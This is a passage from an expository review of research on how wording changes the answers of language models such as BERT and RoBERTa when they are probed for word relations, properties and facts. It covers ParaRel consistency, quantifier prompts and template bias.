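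These gaps affect the comparison of templates as well as the overall score. A template that tends to produce true but unlisted adjectives will look worse than it is. Since the judges saw answers to only one template, nobody knows whether the other ten would have gained more or less from a human check. For the hypernym templates, a human check changed which one looked best.

### Hiding the quantifier

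A prompt can also include the property and mask the quantifier, as in "[MASK] bananas are healthy". Apidianaki and Garí Soler used judgements from an earlier study in which three native speakers chose "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all" for each noun-property pair. Set A contains 788 pairs whose property holds for all or most members, such as healthy bananas. Set B contains 808 pairs whose property holds less widely, such as red apples.

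If BERT used this distinction, "all" and "most" should rank high for Set A, and "some" should come first for Set B. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of each quantifier among all words in the vocabulary. A word that always ranked fifth would score 0.2.

| Quantifier | BERT-base, Set A | BERT-base, Set B | BERT-large, Set A | BERT-large, Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.221 |
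| most | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.235 | 0.196 |
| some | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.201 | 0.166 |

The score for "all" hardly changes between the sets, and "some" ranks lower in Set B, where it should rank higher. When both words were among BERT-base's ten most probable, "all" ranked above "some" more often in Set B (about 66% of prompts) than in Set A (56%), the reverse of what should happen. Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that BERT does not distinguish properties by how widely they hold, and that its ranking of these words largely follows how common they are in general.

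The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the test compares words to which BERT-base often gave a probability close to zero. The model ranked "the" first for 85.7% of the Set A prompts, with an average probability of 0.63. "The bananas are healthy" is a good sentence, so the prompts gave no reason to prefer a quantifier. It is also strange to count "some" as wrong for Set A, since if all bananas are healthy, some are.

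Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues instead tested which quantifier, if any, best fits a given property. They compared how predictable "stripes" is after "all tigers have", "most tigers have", "some tigers have" and plain "tigers have", and counted the wording that made it most predictable as the best fit. They ran the test on Mistral-7B, a generative model, using 2,873 human-written sentences, each with its surrounding text. For each group of sentences ("all", "most", "some" or no quantifier), the most frequent best fit was the wording the writers had used. The effect disappeared when they measured the predictability of the whole sentence instead.

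Mistral-7B is far larger than BERT, and matching a writer's choice of words is different from knowing how many tigers have stripes. But the contrast between the two measures shows that one scoring method can detect a model's response to quantifiers when another misses it. BERT's failure to predict the hidden quantifier is therefore weak evidence that it has learned nothing about how widely properties hold.

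### What training on examples adds

Apidianaki and Garí Soler also looked for this information without a prompt. They trained a classifier to decide whether an adjective describes a property that holds for most or all members of a noun's class. Its input came from BERT's vectors for the noun in a sentence with the adjective ("a small tangerine") and the same sentence without it ("a tangerine"). They reasoned that a typical adjective adds little, so removing it should barely change the noun's vector.

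Half of the 1,566 pairs described typical properties, and no adjective in the test data appeared in the training data. The classifier was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the best classifier on fixed word vectors and about 51% for always answering "typical". Training BERT itself on the task raised accuracy to 69.7%.

In another task, a fine-tuned BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies a second that adds an adjective, such as whether "our culture has changed" implies "our traditional culture has changed". BERT reached an F-score of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for an earlier neural network and 0.73 for people. Apidianaki and Garí Soler take these results to show that BERT can use knowledge of properties once it has seen suitable examples, even though that knowledge is hard to retrieve with prompts.

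The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The classifier receives the adjective and answers yes or no, which is much easier than picking the adjective from 30,000 tokens. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a good score afterwards may partly reflect what it learned from the examples. In the sentence task, a simple rule that gave each adjective its most frequent answer from the training data scored 0.68, almost as high as BERT, and was right slightly more often overall.

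The type of sentence may also have given the classifier an unintended clue. For 588 pairs, Apidianaki and Garí Soler found no natural sentence and used a template such as "raspberries are edible". Some of the untypical pairs came from the same web text as the natural sentences, so they would normally have had a natural sentence, and a template may have been a sign that a property was typical. Given only the adjective and noun, the classifier was right 58.6% of the time, about the same as with fixed word vectors. The safest conclusion is that BERT's vectors contain some information about typical properties, and that a low score on a prompt does not measure how much.

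### Six relations, with people for comparison

Without human scores on the same prompts, it is hard to tell whether a model's errors come from missing knowledge, a bad template or a poor list of gold answers. Cao and colleagues gave the same prompts to six models and 48 people. The prompts covered six relations, which were category (hypernym), member (hyponym), whole, part, opposite and synonym. Each relation has four to nine templates, for a total of 40 templates and 10,507 prompts. The blank always comes last so that generative models can answer too.

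Their scoring fixes several of the faults described above. They count any answer in an expanded list as correct, with an average of nine accepted categories per word but only about one accepted opposite. Where the blank follows an article, they ran the prompt with both "a" and "an" and added the two sets of probabilities, weighted by how common each article is in American English. This keeps the article from giving away the first letter of the answer.

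They scored the first answer to each template separately and averaged the scores, rather than combining the templates into a prompt ensemble. A word that a model gets right with three templates out of six therefore scores 0.5. A strong template cannot make up for a weak one, so the average measures both the model's knowledge and its stability across templates.

On this average, people scored 90% for opposites and between 54% and 75% for the other relations. The best model reached 57% for opposites and typically about 30% for the others. The gap is very different when each model gets its best template for each relation, as this table shows (percentage of first answers that were correct).

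| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 34 | 47 | 42 | 46 |
| Member | 29 | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Whole | 36 | 33 | 39 | 45 |
| Part | 22 | 33 | 8 | 19 |
| Opposite | 65 | 60 | 86 | 84 |
| Synonym | 14 | 27 | 55 | 65 |

Llama-3-8B averages 57% on opposites across the nine templates but reaches 86% with "the word x has an opposite meaning of the word [MASK]", close to the human 90%, so wording can explain most of its gap on this relation. For categories, members, wholes and parts, no model reaches 54% with its best template, even though choosing the template by its score on the test items favours the models. Wording therefore cannot explain most of the gap on these four relations.

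The best wording also depends on the kind of model. For opposites, both sizes of BERT did best with "it is not likely to be both x and [MASK]", and RoBERTa-large with "if something is x, then it can not also be [MASK]". Both Llama models did best with templates that mention words and their meanings. The same was true for synonyms, where BERT did best with "is also known as".

The human scores also have limits. Four people answered each prompt with up to five nouns, and the most frequent noun counted as the human answer, so each model is compared with a small group. Some human answers were marked wrong only because the gold lists were incomplete. When asked for the whole that a professor is part of, people and all the models answered "university" with six of the seven templates, but the gold list did not include it.

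The test of whether the spread of scores differs between templates gave much the same result as for categories. For first answers, the spread differed for all six models on members and wholes, and for four of the six on parts, opposites and synonyms. Cao and colleagues again found insufficient evidence of a difference for people. But when answers are either right or wrong, a template with 40% correct has the same spread as one with 60% correct. The test can therefore miss real differences in accuracy, especially near 50%, and most of the human averages are closer to 50% than the models' are.

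### When the answer should change and does not

The models' answers changed too much between templates for the same relation, and often too little between templates for different relations. When the prompt was "an answer is similar to a(n) [MASK]", people answered "response", "reply" and "solution", but five of the six models answered "question", the opposite of "answer". The masked language models tended to rank opposites of the target word high, whichever relation the prompt described.

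Cao and colleagues measure this confusion by comparing ranks. For a prompt that describes relation r, let δ(r, s) be the average position of the words that stand in relation s to the target, from 0 at the top of the list to 1 at the bottom. The separation between the two relations is then

D(r, s) = max(δ(r, s) − δ(r, r), 0)

D is large when the right words rank well above words from the other relation. The summary score amounts to the sum of D over all 30 ordered pairs of relations. People scored 21.3 (an average of 0.71 per pair), Llama-3-70B, the best model, scored 12.3 (0.41), and BERT-base scored 7.5 (0.25).

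Words with several meanings are a problem for these relations too. "Night" is the opposite of "day" in one sense of "day" and part of it in another. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, replaced the words with dictionary definitions. They asked 17 current models to name the relation between two definitions, once in each order. A model had to get both orders right, for example by labelling one order "category" and the reverse "member".

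No model, including two versions of GPT-5.6, reached an average F-score above 0.5, though the models had to answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. When a model got only one order of a category pair right, such as robin and bird, it usually gave both orders the same label, as if a bird were also a kind of robin. When it gave such a pair two labels that were consistent but wrong, it called the definitions opposites more than half the time. Frequent phrases such as "day and night" cannot easily explain that mistake, because the words being defined do not appear.

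Replacing technical terms such as "meronym" with plain descriptions such as "is a part of" made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Adding five worked examples to the prompt significantly improved eight of the 17 models, but the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without examples, fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

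## How paraphrases change the facts a model retrieves

Even smaller edits than the ones that changed BERT's categories and properties can affect factual prompts. Jiang and colleagues changed a template for athletes' positions from "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position", and accuracy rose by 23.2 percentage points. The table lists this and other edits from the same work.

| Relation | Gain (points) | Original template | New template |
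|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a team | 23.2 | x plays in y position | x plays at y position |
| Country of origin | 10.8 | x was created in y | x was made in y |
| Country of origin | 10.0 | x was created in y | x is created in y |
| Religion | 60.0 | x is affiliated with the y religion | x who converted to y |
| Subclass | 22.7 | x is a subclass of y | x is a type of y |
| Record label | 17.2 | x is represented by music label y | x recorded for y |
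| Place of death | 4.6 | x died in y | x died at his home in y |

The one-word edits don't change the question, but some of the longer rewordings do. A person can belong to a religion without having converted to it, and most people do not die at home. Grammar may also explain part of the 60-point gain for religion. In the original template, the blank comes before the word "religion", where an adjective such as "Islamic" fits better than a noun such as "Islam".

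These gains are also among the largest, so they exaggerate the typical effect. When Jiang and colleagues picked the best template for each relation using a separate set of facts, average accuracy over all 41 relations rose from 31.1% to 34.1% for BERT-base and from 32.3% to 39.4% for BERT-large.

Rewording a prompt can also correct the model's answer without raising the probability of the right word. For "DirectX is developed by [MASK]", BERT gave "Intel" a probability of about 35% and "Microsoft" 11%. For "DirectX is created by [MASK]", "Microsoft" was still at 11% but ranked first because "Intel" had dropped to 10%.

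### How far two templates diverge

Accuracy alone does not show whether two templates retrieve the same facts. Jiang and colleagues therefore define the divergence between templates tᵢ and tⱼ as

Div(tᵢ, tⱼ) = (number of facts for which exactly one of the two templates gives the gold answer) / |R|

where |R| is the number of facts tested for the relation. Suppose one template is right on facts 1 to 50 out of 100 and another on facts 31 to 80 (the numbers are invented). Both score 50%, but their divergence is 60%. Divergence can never be smaller than the difference in accuracy, so "plays in" and "plays at" must diverge on at least 23.2% of the facts.

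Jiang and colleagues found that divergence grew only weakly with edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one template into the other. In their templates, which a program had collected from Wikipedia sentences, the correlation was 0.25, so edit distance accounts for about 6% of the variation. Even that figure may overstate the effect of wording alone, because some of the collected templates, such as "x, y", barely express the relation and would differ from a normal template in meaning as well as wording.

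Divergence also does not count cases where a model changes from one wrong answer to another. To catch these changes, researchers have to compare the answers themselves, using templates that people have checked for equivalent meaning.

### ParaRel and its templates

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel to test how paraphrases change the facts a model retrieves. It contains 328 templates for 38 of the 41 T-REx relations in LAMA. They left out the other three because they were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of answers. Each included relation has 2 to 20 templates, with an average of 8.63.

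The annotators started from LAMA's template for each relation and added the correct paraphrases from Jiang and colleagues' automatically generated collection. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned suitable ones into templates. Finally, they wrote more paraphrases. Two other experts corrected the whole set and discarded any template they could not agree on.

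To check the result, Elazar and colleagues showed graduate students in language processing 156 pairs of templates that were supposed to be paraphrases and 61 pairs that were not. The students' judgements matched the intended labels for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the others. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the students could revise any judgement that differed from the intended label.

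The paraphrases vary a lot in how much they change. In a sample of 100 pairs, 41 replaced a word or phrase with a synonym, as in "[X] died in [Y]" and "[X] expired at [Y]". Sixteen changed only function words such as "is" or "of", and ten changed the tense. Others turned an active verb into a passive one, swapped the order of subject and object, or added a redundant word, such as "common" in "shares a common border with". Some pairs combined several of these changes.

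The restricted candidate sets limited a model's answers about a place of birth to names such as Paris, London and Tokyo. Elazar and colleagues also removed facts whose object was not a single token in every model's vocabulary, which left 26,813 facts.

### Counting agreement

If a relation has n templates, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For each fact, consistency is the share of these pairs in which both templates produce the same answer:

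consistency = (number of agreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Elazar and colleagues average this over the facts in each relation, then over relations. They also report accuracy with LAMA's original template and a stricter accuracy that counts a fact as correct only if every template retrieves it.

The table shows five of their examples from BERT-large, each with three templates and therefore three pairs.

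| Subject | Gold answer | Answers to the three templates | Agreeing pairs | All correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 | no |
| Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 | no |
| iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 | no |
| Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 | no |
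| Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 | yes |

For the Nissan car, the templates were "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is created by [Y]" and "[X], created by [Y]". Only two of the answers match, and both are Renault, so the one pair that counts towards consistency is wrong. The answers for Yahoo! Messenger are all consistent and all wrong, even though the right answer is part of the product's name. For iCloud, the divergence measure would be zero because no template produces the right answer, while consistency is also zero because no two answers match.

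Consistency falls quickly when a model answers a few templates differently from the rest. With nine templates, a single different answer breaks eight of the 36 pairs and lowers consistency to 78%. If the model gives one answer to seven templates and another to the remaining two, 21 + 1 = 22 pairs agree, so a model that gives the same answer to most wordings can still score only 61%.

This way of scoring makes sense only if each subject has one right answer, which is true of 31 of the 38 relations. In the other seven, a subject can have several. For example, BERT-large filled in three templates for a country that borders Albania with Greece, Turkey and Kosovo, and both Greece and Kosovo are right. Elazar and colleagues report agreement on these seven relations separately, and it was 52.9% for BERT-large.

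### How BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT compare

The next table gives the main results in percent, averaged over relations. It includes the smallest and largest versions of ALBERT, a variant of BERT. A fact is "known" if at least one template retrieves it and "unknown" if none does. The last row shows the results of always naming the relation's most common object.

| Model | Accuracy, LAMA template | Right with at least one template | Right with every template | Consistency | Consistency, known facts | Consistency, unknown facts |
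|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 | 63.8 | 46.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 48.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 56.2 | 16.4 | 52.1 | 56.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 46.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 45.8 | 16.7 | 49.8 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 58.8 | 23.8 | 52.1 | 57.5 | 40.5 |
| Most common object | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

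BERT-large retrieves 65.7% of the facts with at least one ParaRel template but only 29.5% with all of them. So for more than half of the facts it can retrieve, at least one template makes it fail. When retrieval must succeed with every template, both RoBERTa models and ALBERT-base score below a baseline that always predicts the most common object.

Both of these measures depend on the number of templates. Each extra template gives the model another chance to get the right answer by luck, or to fail on a fact it otherwise gets right. BERT-large fails to retrieve about a third of the facts with any template. Elazar and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the models do not store a large part of T-REx, since bad wording is a weak explanation for failure on all eight or nine templates.

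BERT-large gives the same answer across paraphrases more often for known facts (65.2%) than for unknown ones (48.1%). The way the facts are sorted may make this gap look smaller than it is. A fact counts as known if at least one paraphrase produces the right answer, and a model that gives many different answers has more chances to produce it, so some facts probably count as known only because the answers varied.

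Two templates can also agree on a wrong answer for a known fact, as with Renault. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) therefore added a measure that counts only pairs in which both answers are correct. On their corrected version of the data, this lowered BERT-large's consistency on known facts from 64% to 57%, so most of the agreeing pairs were correct.

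Consistency varies widely between relations. BERT-large is 92% consistent on one relation about capitals but 44% consistent on the relation between a thing and its owner. On the relation between a work and its original language, consistency ranges from 52% to 90% depending on the model. Accuracy and consistency tend to rise together, with correlations ranging from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large.

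But a model can be consistent without being accurate. Elazar and colleagues also tested versions of RoBERTa trained on smaller samples of Wikipedia and books. The version trained on a million words was right 11.2% of the time and had a consistency of 37.1%. With a hundred million words, accuracy nearly doubled to 22.1%, but consistency was lower, at 31.5%. The million-word version also had far fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not explain these differences.

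BERT's lead over RoBERTa here is surprising, since RoBERTa does better on many other tasks. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the cause is Wikipedia, which is the main source of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's and ALBERT's. Their results support this only in part. A RoBERTa model trained on a billion words of Wikipedia and books had a consistency of 50.6%, close to the 52.1% of the full RoBERTa-base. If the share of Wikipedia were the whole explanation, the score should have been closer to BERT-base's 58.5%, though BERT was also trained on about three times as much text.

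All these results are for English. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applies the same test to multilingual models and reports considerably lower consistency in other languages.

### Faults in the facts and the templates

Some of the disagreement comes from ParaRel itself. Hagström and colleagues found that the same subject sometimes appears twice for one relation. "SNES-CD", for instance, has both Sony and Nintendo as its producer, although each subject is supposed to have only one right answer. "Audi R8" appears twice because Wikidata has separate entries for a racing car and a sports car of that name.

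They removed every such entry and dropped the official-language relation, where 280 of 900 entries were duplicates because a country can have several official languages. The corrected version, ParaRel*, has 30 single-answer relations and 21,830 facts, down from 31 relations and 23,097 facts. The corrections hardly changed BERT-large's scores, which were 48% for accuracy, 60% for consistency and 29% for strict accuracy.

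Other faults remain in ParaRel*, but Hagström and colleagues measured their effect by comparing affected and unaffected items:

| Possible fault | Example | BERT-large consistency, affected | BERT-large consistency, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two templates is unidiomatic | "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" | 48 | 72 |
| The answer does not fit the sentence | "Solar Mass is named after Sun" | 45 | 59 |
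| Candidate answers overlap in meaning | "Glasgow" and "Scotland" for a birthplace | 51 | 67 |
| The subject contains the answer | "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia" | 81 | 55 |

ParaRel's consistency score counts overlapping answers such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as a disagreement, even though Elazar and colleagues say that a city and its country do not contradict each other. So a consistency of 61% does not mean that the model contradicts itself in the other 39% of pairs.

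Names that contain the answer have the opposite effect. A model can complete "Nokia N9 is produced by [MASK]" by copying "Nokia" from the prompt, and this works with almost any template. Part of BERT-large's consistency may therefore come from copying rather than knowledge of the product.

The comparisons cover different groups of relations, with between three and 30 in each, so the effects cannot simply be added up. Relations also differ in ways that Hagström and colleagues did not separate. For example, the continent relation has only five candidate answers, so even random guesses would agree fairly often. Unidiomatic templates make the inconsistency look worse, but in the six relations that have some, BERT-large still gave different answers to 28% of the pairs in which both templates were good English.

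### Changing only the sentence structure

A paraphrase can change the words, the sentence structure, or both. To separate the two kinds of change, Elazar and colleagues used a parser, a program that finds the grammatical links between words. They treated two templates as having the same structure if the same chain of links connected the subject to the object in both.

BERT-large's consistency was 67.5% when templates shared the same main words and differed only in structure. It was 78.7% when the structure also matched and the templates differed only in details such as tense or word order, so about one pair in five still produced different answers.

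Both figures are higher than the overall 61.1%, which suggests that new words lower the score more than a new structure does. However, the comparison uses only the relations that have suitable pairs, and these may be easier. RoBERTa-large scored 69.7% when only the structure differed, slightly above BERT-large, but it scored almost five points lower than BERT-large overall. This lower overall score may come mainly from its response to synonyms.

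Linzbach, Tressel and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Prompt Syntax*, rewrote LAMA's templates by hand as longer sentences. For example, "The capital of [S] is [O]" became "[S] is a country and it's capital is [O]". BERT-large's P@1 on T-REx was 30.2% with LAMA's simple sentences and between 16.3% and 18.0% with the three kinds of longer sentence.

The drop was much smaller on the two one-to-one relations. P@1 fell from 70.7% to 69.5% with two joined main clauses and to 67.6% with a subordinate clause, but to 58.2% with both. A country and its capital may be so closely associated that the sentence around them has little effect.

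The overall drop is hard to attribute to structure alone because the longer templates also add information, such as the fact that the subject is a country, and some contain spelling mistakes such as "it's capital" and "who's capital".

### Separating structure from added information

*Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConPare-LAMA, a test that varies a prompt's structure and information independently. Each relation has one short core sentence, such as "[S] natively speaks [MASK]". The researchers can add the type of the subject (for Paris, a city), the type of the answer (for France, a country), or both.

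This information can take two forms. One is a clause, as in "Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK]" or "Paris is the capital of [MASK], which is a country". The other is an appositive, a noun placed beside the name it describes, as in "The city Paris is the capital of [MASK]". Each of the three combinations of information can take either form, so with the core sentence there are seven kinds of prompt per relation.

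The test covers 60 relations from T-REx, Google-RE and ConceptNet. Wikidata lists many possible types for most of its relations. For example, Paris could be a city, an area or a geographic region. Trying all the types with all the facts produces about 34 million different prompts.

Linzbach and colleagues ran the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and LUKE, which is based on RoBERTa and has extra training on named entities. The table shows P@1 in percent on the 29,523 T-REx facts.

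| Added information | Form | BERT | RoBERTa | LUKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | core sentence | 27.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Type of subject | clause | 33.6 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| Type of subject | appositive | 32.1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Type of answer | clause | 36.5 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Type of answer | appositive | 26.3 | 25.7 | 23.4 |

Whether a prompt uses a clause or an appositive changes the score by between eight and eleven points when it states the answer's type, but by less than two when it states the subject's type. BERT's score rises by almost nine points when a clause states that the answer is a country, and falls slightly when an appositive gives the same information.

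The gains over the core sentence are a best case. For each fact, Linzbach and colleagues chose the type that gave the correct answer the highest probability, which requires already knowing the answer. For T-REx relations, they could choose from an average of about 12 types for the subject and eight for the answer. This selection probably helps explain why added information improved scores here, while the 2023 handwritten sentences lowered them. The comparison between clauses and appositives is fairer because both benefit from the same kind of selection.

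Stating the type of the answer also makes the question easier. Adding "which is a country" makes the model less likely to name a city or a continent, much as ParaRel's restricted candidate sets do. A higher score with this clause therefore does not show that the sentence without it was a bad way to ask the same question.

Putting both types of information into one sentence did not reliably add their benefits. This worked well for RoBERTa when the information was in clauses, but some other pairings of model and form scored worse than the results for single-type prompts suggested, so information that helps on its own can interfere when more is added.

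The form also affected how certain the models were. Linzbach and colleagues measured the entropy of the predictions, which is low when a few words have most of the probability. They included only facts whose correct answer was already among the model's top ten predictions for the core sentence. As they added well-chosen information, entropy fell when the information was in clauses and rose when it was in appositives.

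The researchers also checked whether models still retrieve the same facts when the prompt changes. RoBERTa answered 6,105 facts correctly with the core sentence. It still answered 4,891 of these (80%) correctly with all three clause prompts, but only 3,281 (54%) with all three appositive prompts. The corresponding shares were 79% and 51% for BERT, and 78% and 51% for LUKE. This happened even though every addition was meant to help and the researchers had picked types that favoured the correct answer. The losses would probably be larger if the types were picked without knowing the answer.

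## Why the wording changes the answer

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change BERT's answer for several reasons, and more than one may apply to a single edit. The most basic is that BERT learned to do something different from what the researcher wants.

### A likely word need not be an answer

BERT learned in training to predict the word a writer had used. A researcher who puts "mauve" into the "type of" template wants a category, but words that often appear near "mauve" are also plausible predictions, which may be why BERT predicted "wine", "coffee" and "grape". The repetitions ("A daisy is a daisy") and the adjectives after "are" can arise in the same way, since they are also normal ways to continue the sentence. Hanna and Mareček point out that their "such as" template never explicitly prompts for a category. A wrong answer to it may mean that BERT lacks the category,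 or only that it continued the phrase in another ordinary way.

The mismatch is easier to see in longer prompts. In one of Ettinger's other tests, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour. BERT-large's top words for the blank were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment", which fit a sentence about neighbours, but none is a tool for cutting lumber. For "Most smokers find that quitting is very [MASK]", its two most probable words were "difficult" and "easy". Both are reasonable guesses for the missing word, even though they contradict each other as answers to a question.

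The less the rest of the sentence narrows down the missing word, the more a single extra word can affect the prediction. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured this by placing one word in front of a sentence. Before "I want to become a [MASK]", for example, they put either "airplane", which is related to the missing word "pilot", or "table", which is not. They defined the benefit of the related word as

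F = −log₂ P(pilot | table, sentence) + log₂ P(pilot | airplane, sentence)

so F is positive when "airplane" makes "pilot" more probable than "table" does. They tested 2,112 sets of words in 11 sentences each, from a neutral one ("the last word of this sentence is [MASK]") to sentences where BERT was almost certain of the missing word. F was largest in the neutral sentence and shrank as the sentence became more informative. Short probing templates often leave many words possible, so they are probably more open to this kind of influence than ordinary sentences are.

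If BERT often fails because the prompt does not make clear what kind of answer is wanted, a worked example should help mainly by clarifying this. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) reports that adding examples of the same relation to factual prompts helped BERT mostly to give the right type of answer, such as a place, and much less to choose the right place.

The mismatch explains less when only suitable answers may compete, as in ParaRel, where BERT-large's answers still often differed between paraphrases.

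### Words that grammar or the vocabulary excludes

A template can also make the right answer difficult or impossible to produce. For instance, BERT cannot fill a single blank with a plural that it splits into several tokens.

The article before a blank has a weaker effect. Ettinger found that BERT nearly always followed "a" with a word beginning with a consonant and "an" with one beginning with a vowel, with exceptions such as "An ant is not a ant". This may be why BERT failed to produce "animal" and "instrument" after "a" in Hanna and Mareček's test, even with a second category member in the prompt. But it also failed to produce "relative" and "cloth", which begin with consonants, so the article can explain only some of the missing categories.

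Such exclusions also don't determine which template scores best. On Hanna and Mareček's second dataset, the "such as" template could not produce categories that begin with a vowel or take several tokens. Its mean average precision was still 20.2, slightly above the 19.8 of the best system trained on examples of the task.

This is the easiest proposed cause to establish, because a researcher can check which answers a template excludes before running the test. But it cannot explain why BERT ranked "trees" above "vehicles" after "cars are", since both words are grammatical single tokens. It also cannot explain the 23-point gain from changing "plays in" to "plays at", because that change leaves the grammar around the blank the same.

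### Familiar phrasings

A template may work better when its wording is common in the training text. Apidianaki and Garí Soler suggest in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* that this is why plural prompts retrieved more properties from BERT. For example, "apples are red" occurs 919 times in Google's counts of word sequences, and "an apple is red" occurs 278 times.

The counts fit the explanation, but they show only a correlation and come from one pair of phrases. Apidianaki and Garí Soler themselves call the explanation an assumption. The two phrases also differ in grammar and slightly in meaning, and either difference could affect BERT directly. The explanation does not fit RoBERTa-large, which did better with singular prompts.

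Hanna and Mareček suspect that "is a type of" scored badly because it is rarer than "is a". However, they did not count either phrase, and adding real sentences, which resemble the training text, did not improve P@1 in their test.

How often writers state a property may also matter. Apidianaki and Garí Soler note that writers seldom state obvious properties, such as that bananas are yellow, whereas an encyclopedia does say that a banana is a fruit. If this matters, every template for properties has a disadvantage that better wording can only partly remove.

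The most direct test would be to change how often a phrase occurs in the training text and retrain the model. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) instead uses a causal analysis to connect models' factual predictions with properties of their training data. This supports the general idea that the statistics of the text influence the answer, but it does not settle whether plural prompts did better because they are more common.

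### Answers that a template favours by itself

A template makes some answers more likely than others even before anyone fills in the target word. As a simplified picture, suppose the probability of an answer is proportional to two factors:

P(y | x, t) ∝ P(y | t) × e(x, y)

Here P(y | t) is the probability of answer y given the template t alone, and e(x, y) measures how strongly the target word x favours y. For example, suppose a template asks for a person's native language, and the person's name favours "Dutch" over "French" by 3 to 1 (the numbers are invented). If the template alone favours "French" by 2 to 1, the answer is "Dutch", by 3 to 2. If a paraphrase favours "French" by 5 to 1, the answer changes to "French", by 5 to 3, although the evidence from the name is the same.

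The second template could still get the higher benchmark score. Most of LAMA's native-language answers are "French", so a template that favours "French" will produce more correct answers, even if it makes the model worse at telling people apart.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* tests this idea with WIKI-UNI, a new dataset that has the same relations as LAMA, but in which every answer within a relation occurs equally often, so favouring a common answer brings no advantage. BERT's P@1 was 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. BERT also tended to predict the same words on both, even though the datasets' gold answers are distributed very differently.

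The drop in P@1 probably exaggerates the effect of the templates, because making all answers equally common brings in more facts with rare answers, and BERT may know fewer of those. A score of 16.5% is also far more than a model could get on most relations by ignoring the target word, so the template does not determine the whole answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers isolated the template's effect by masking the name as well as the answer, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". BERT's predictions for the answer correlated with those it made when the prompt included a real name.

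*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* compares handwritten templates with better-scoring ones that earlier researchers had collected from text or generated automatically. For each set, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the predictions from the template alone and LAMA's gold answers. The divergence is smaller for the better-scoring templates, and the paper concludes that they owe much of their advantage to a good fit with LAMA's most common answers.

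Such a correlation could also arise if templates that express the relation clearly both retrieve more facts and make the usual answers more likely. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) provides stronger evidence because it removes the template's bias toward certain answers. The method runs the model on the prompt without a target word and uses the resulting vector to correct the prediction for the full prompt. After the correction, the best automatic prompts scored close to the handwritten ones, so most of their earlier advantage came from this bias. The correction also improved retrieval in Llama 2, a much larger generative model.

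Tests of word meaning have the same problem. With Hanna and Mareček's "favorite" template, the model gave one of five default answers, most often "word", for almost half of the second dataset.

### What the vectors at the blank contain

Elazar and colleagues looked inside the models for the template's influence. They filled ParaRel's templates with subjects and took the last layer's vector at the blank, which the model then turns into word scores. If this vector mainly represented a fact, all the paraphrases about France should produce similar vectors, and the paraphrases about Japan should form another group.

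In a plot of the vectors for capitals, most groups consisted of different countries in the same template, even though BERT-large's answers for that relation are very consistent. Elazar and colleagues also clustered the vectors for each relation, once into as many groups as there were templates and once into as many as there were subjects. The groups matched the templates better than they matched the subjects. Using the gold answers in place of the subjects gave similar results.

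There is little evidence that this clustering causes the inconsistent answers. If it did, relations whose vectors depend more on the template should have lower consistency, but across relations, the correlation between cluster quality and consistency was close to zero. The one exception was a version of BERT-large trained to predict whole words instead of pieces of words, with a correlation of about 0.40. Elazar and colleagues tested several models, so a single result of this size could be due to chance.

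The way a model turns a vector into an answer explains how the two can come apart. Leaving out some details, the score of a word y is the product w_y · h, where h is the vector at the blank and w_y is a vector the model has learned for that word. Whether "Paris" beats "London" depends only on

(w_Paris − w_London) · h

A new template can move the vector h a long way without affecting the difference between the two cities' scores, for example by changing features that matter equally for both. It can also move h only slightly and reverse the cities' order if their scores were nearly equal. The distance between vectors therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the answer will change. Elazar and colleagues likewise conclude that only part of the vector's content determines the model's behaviour.

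### When the question changes and the answer stays

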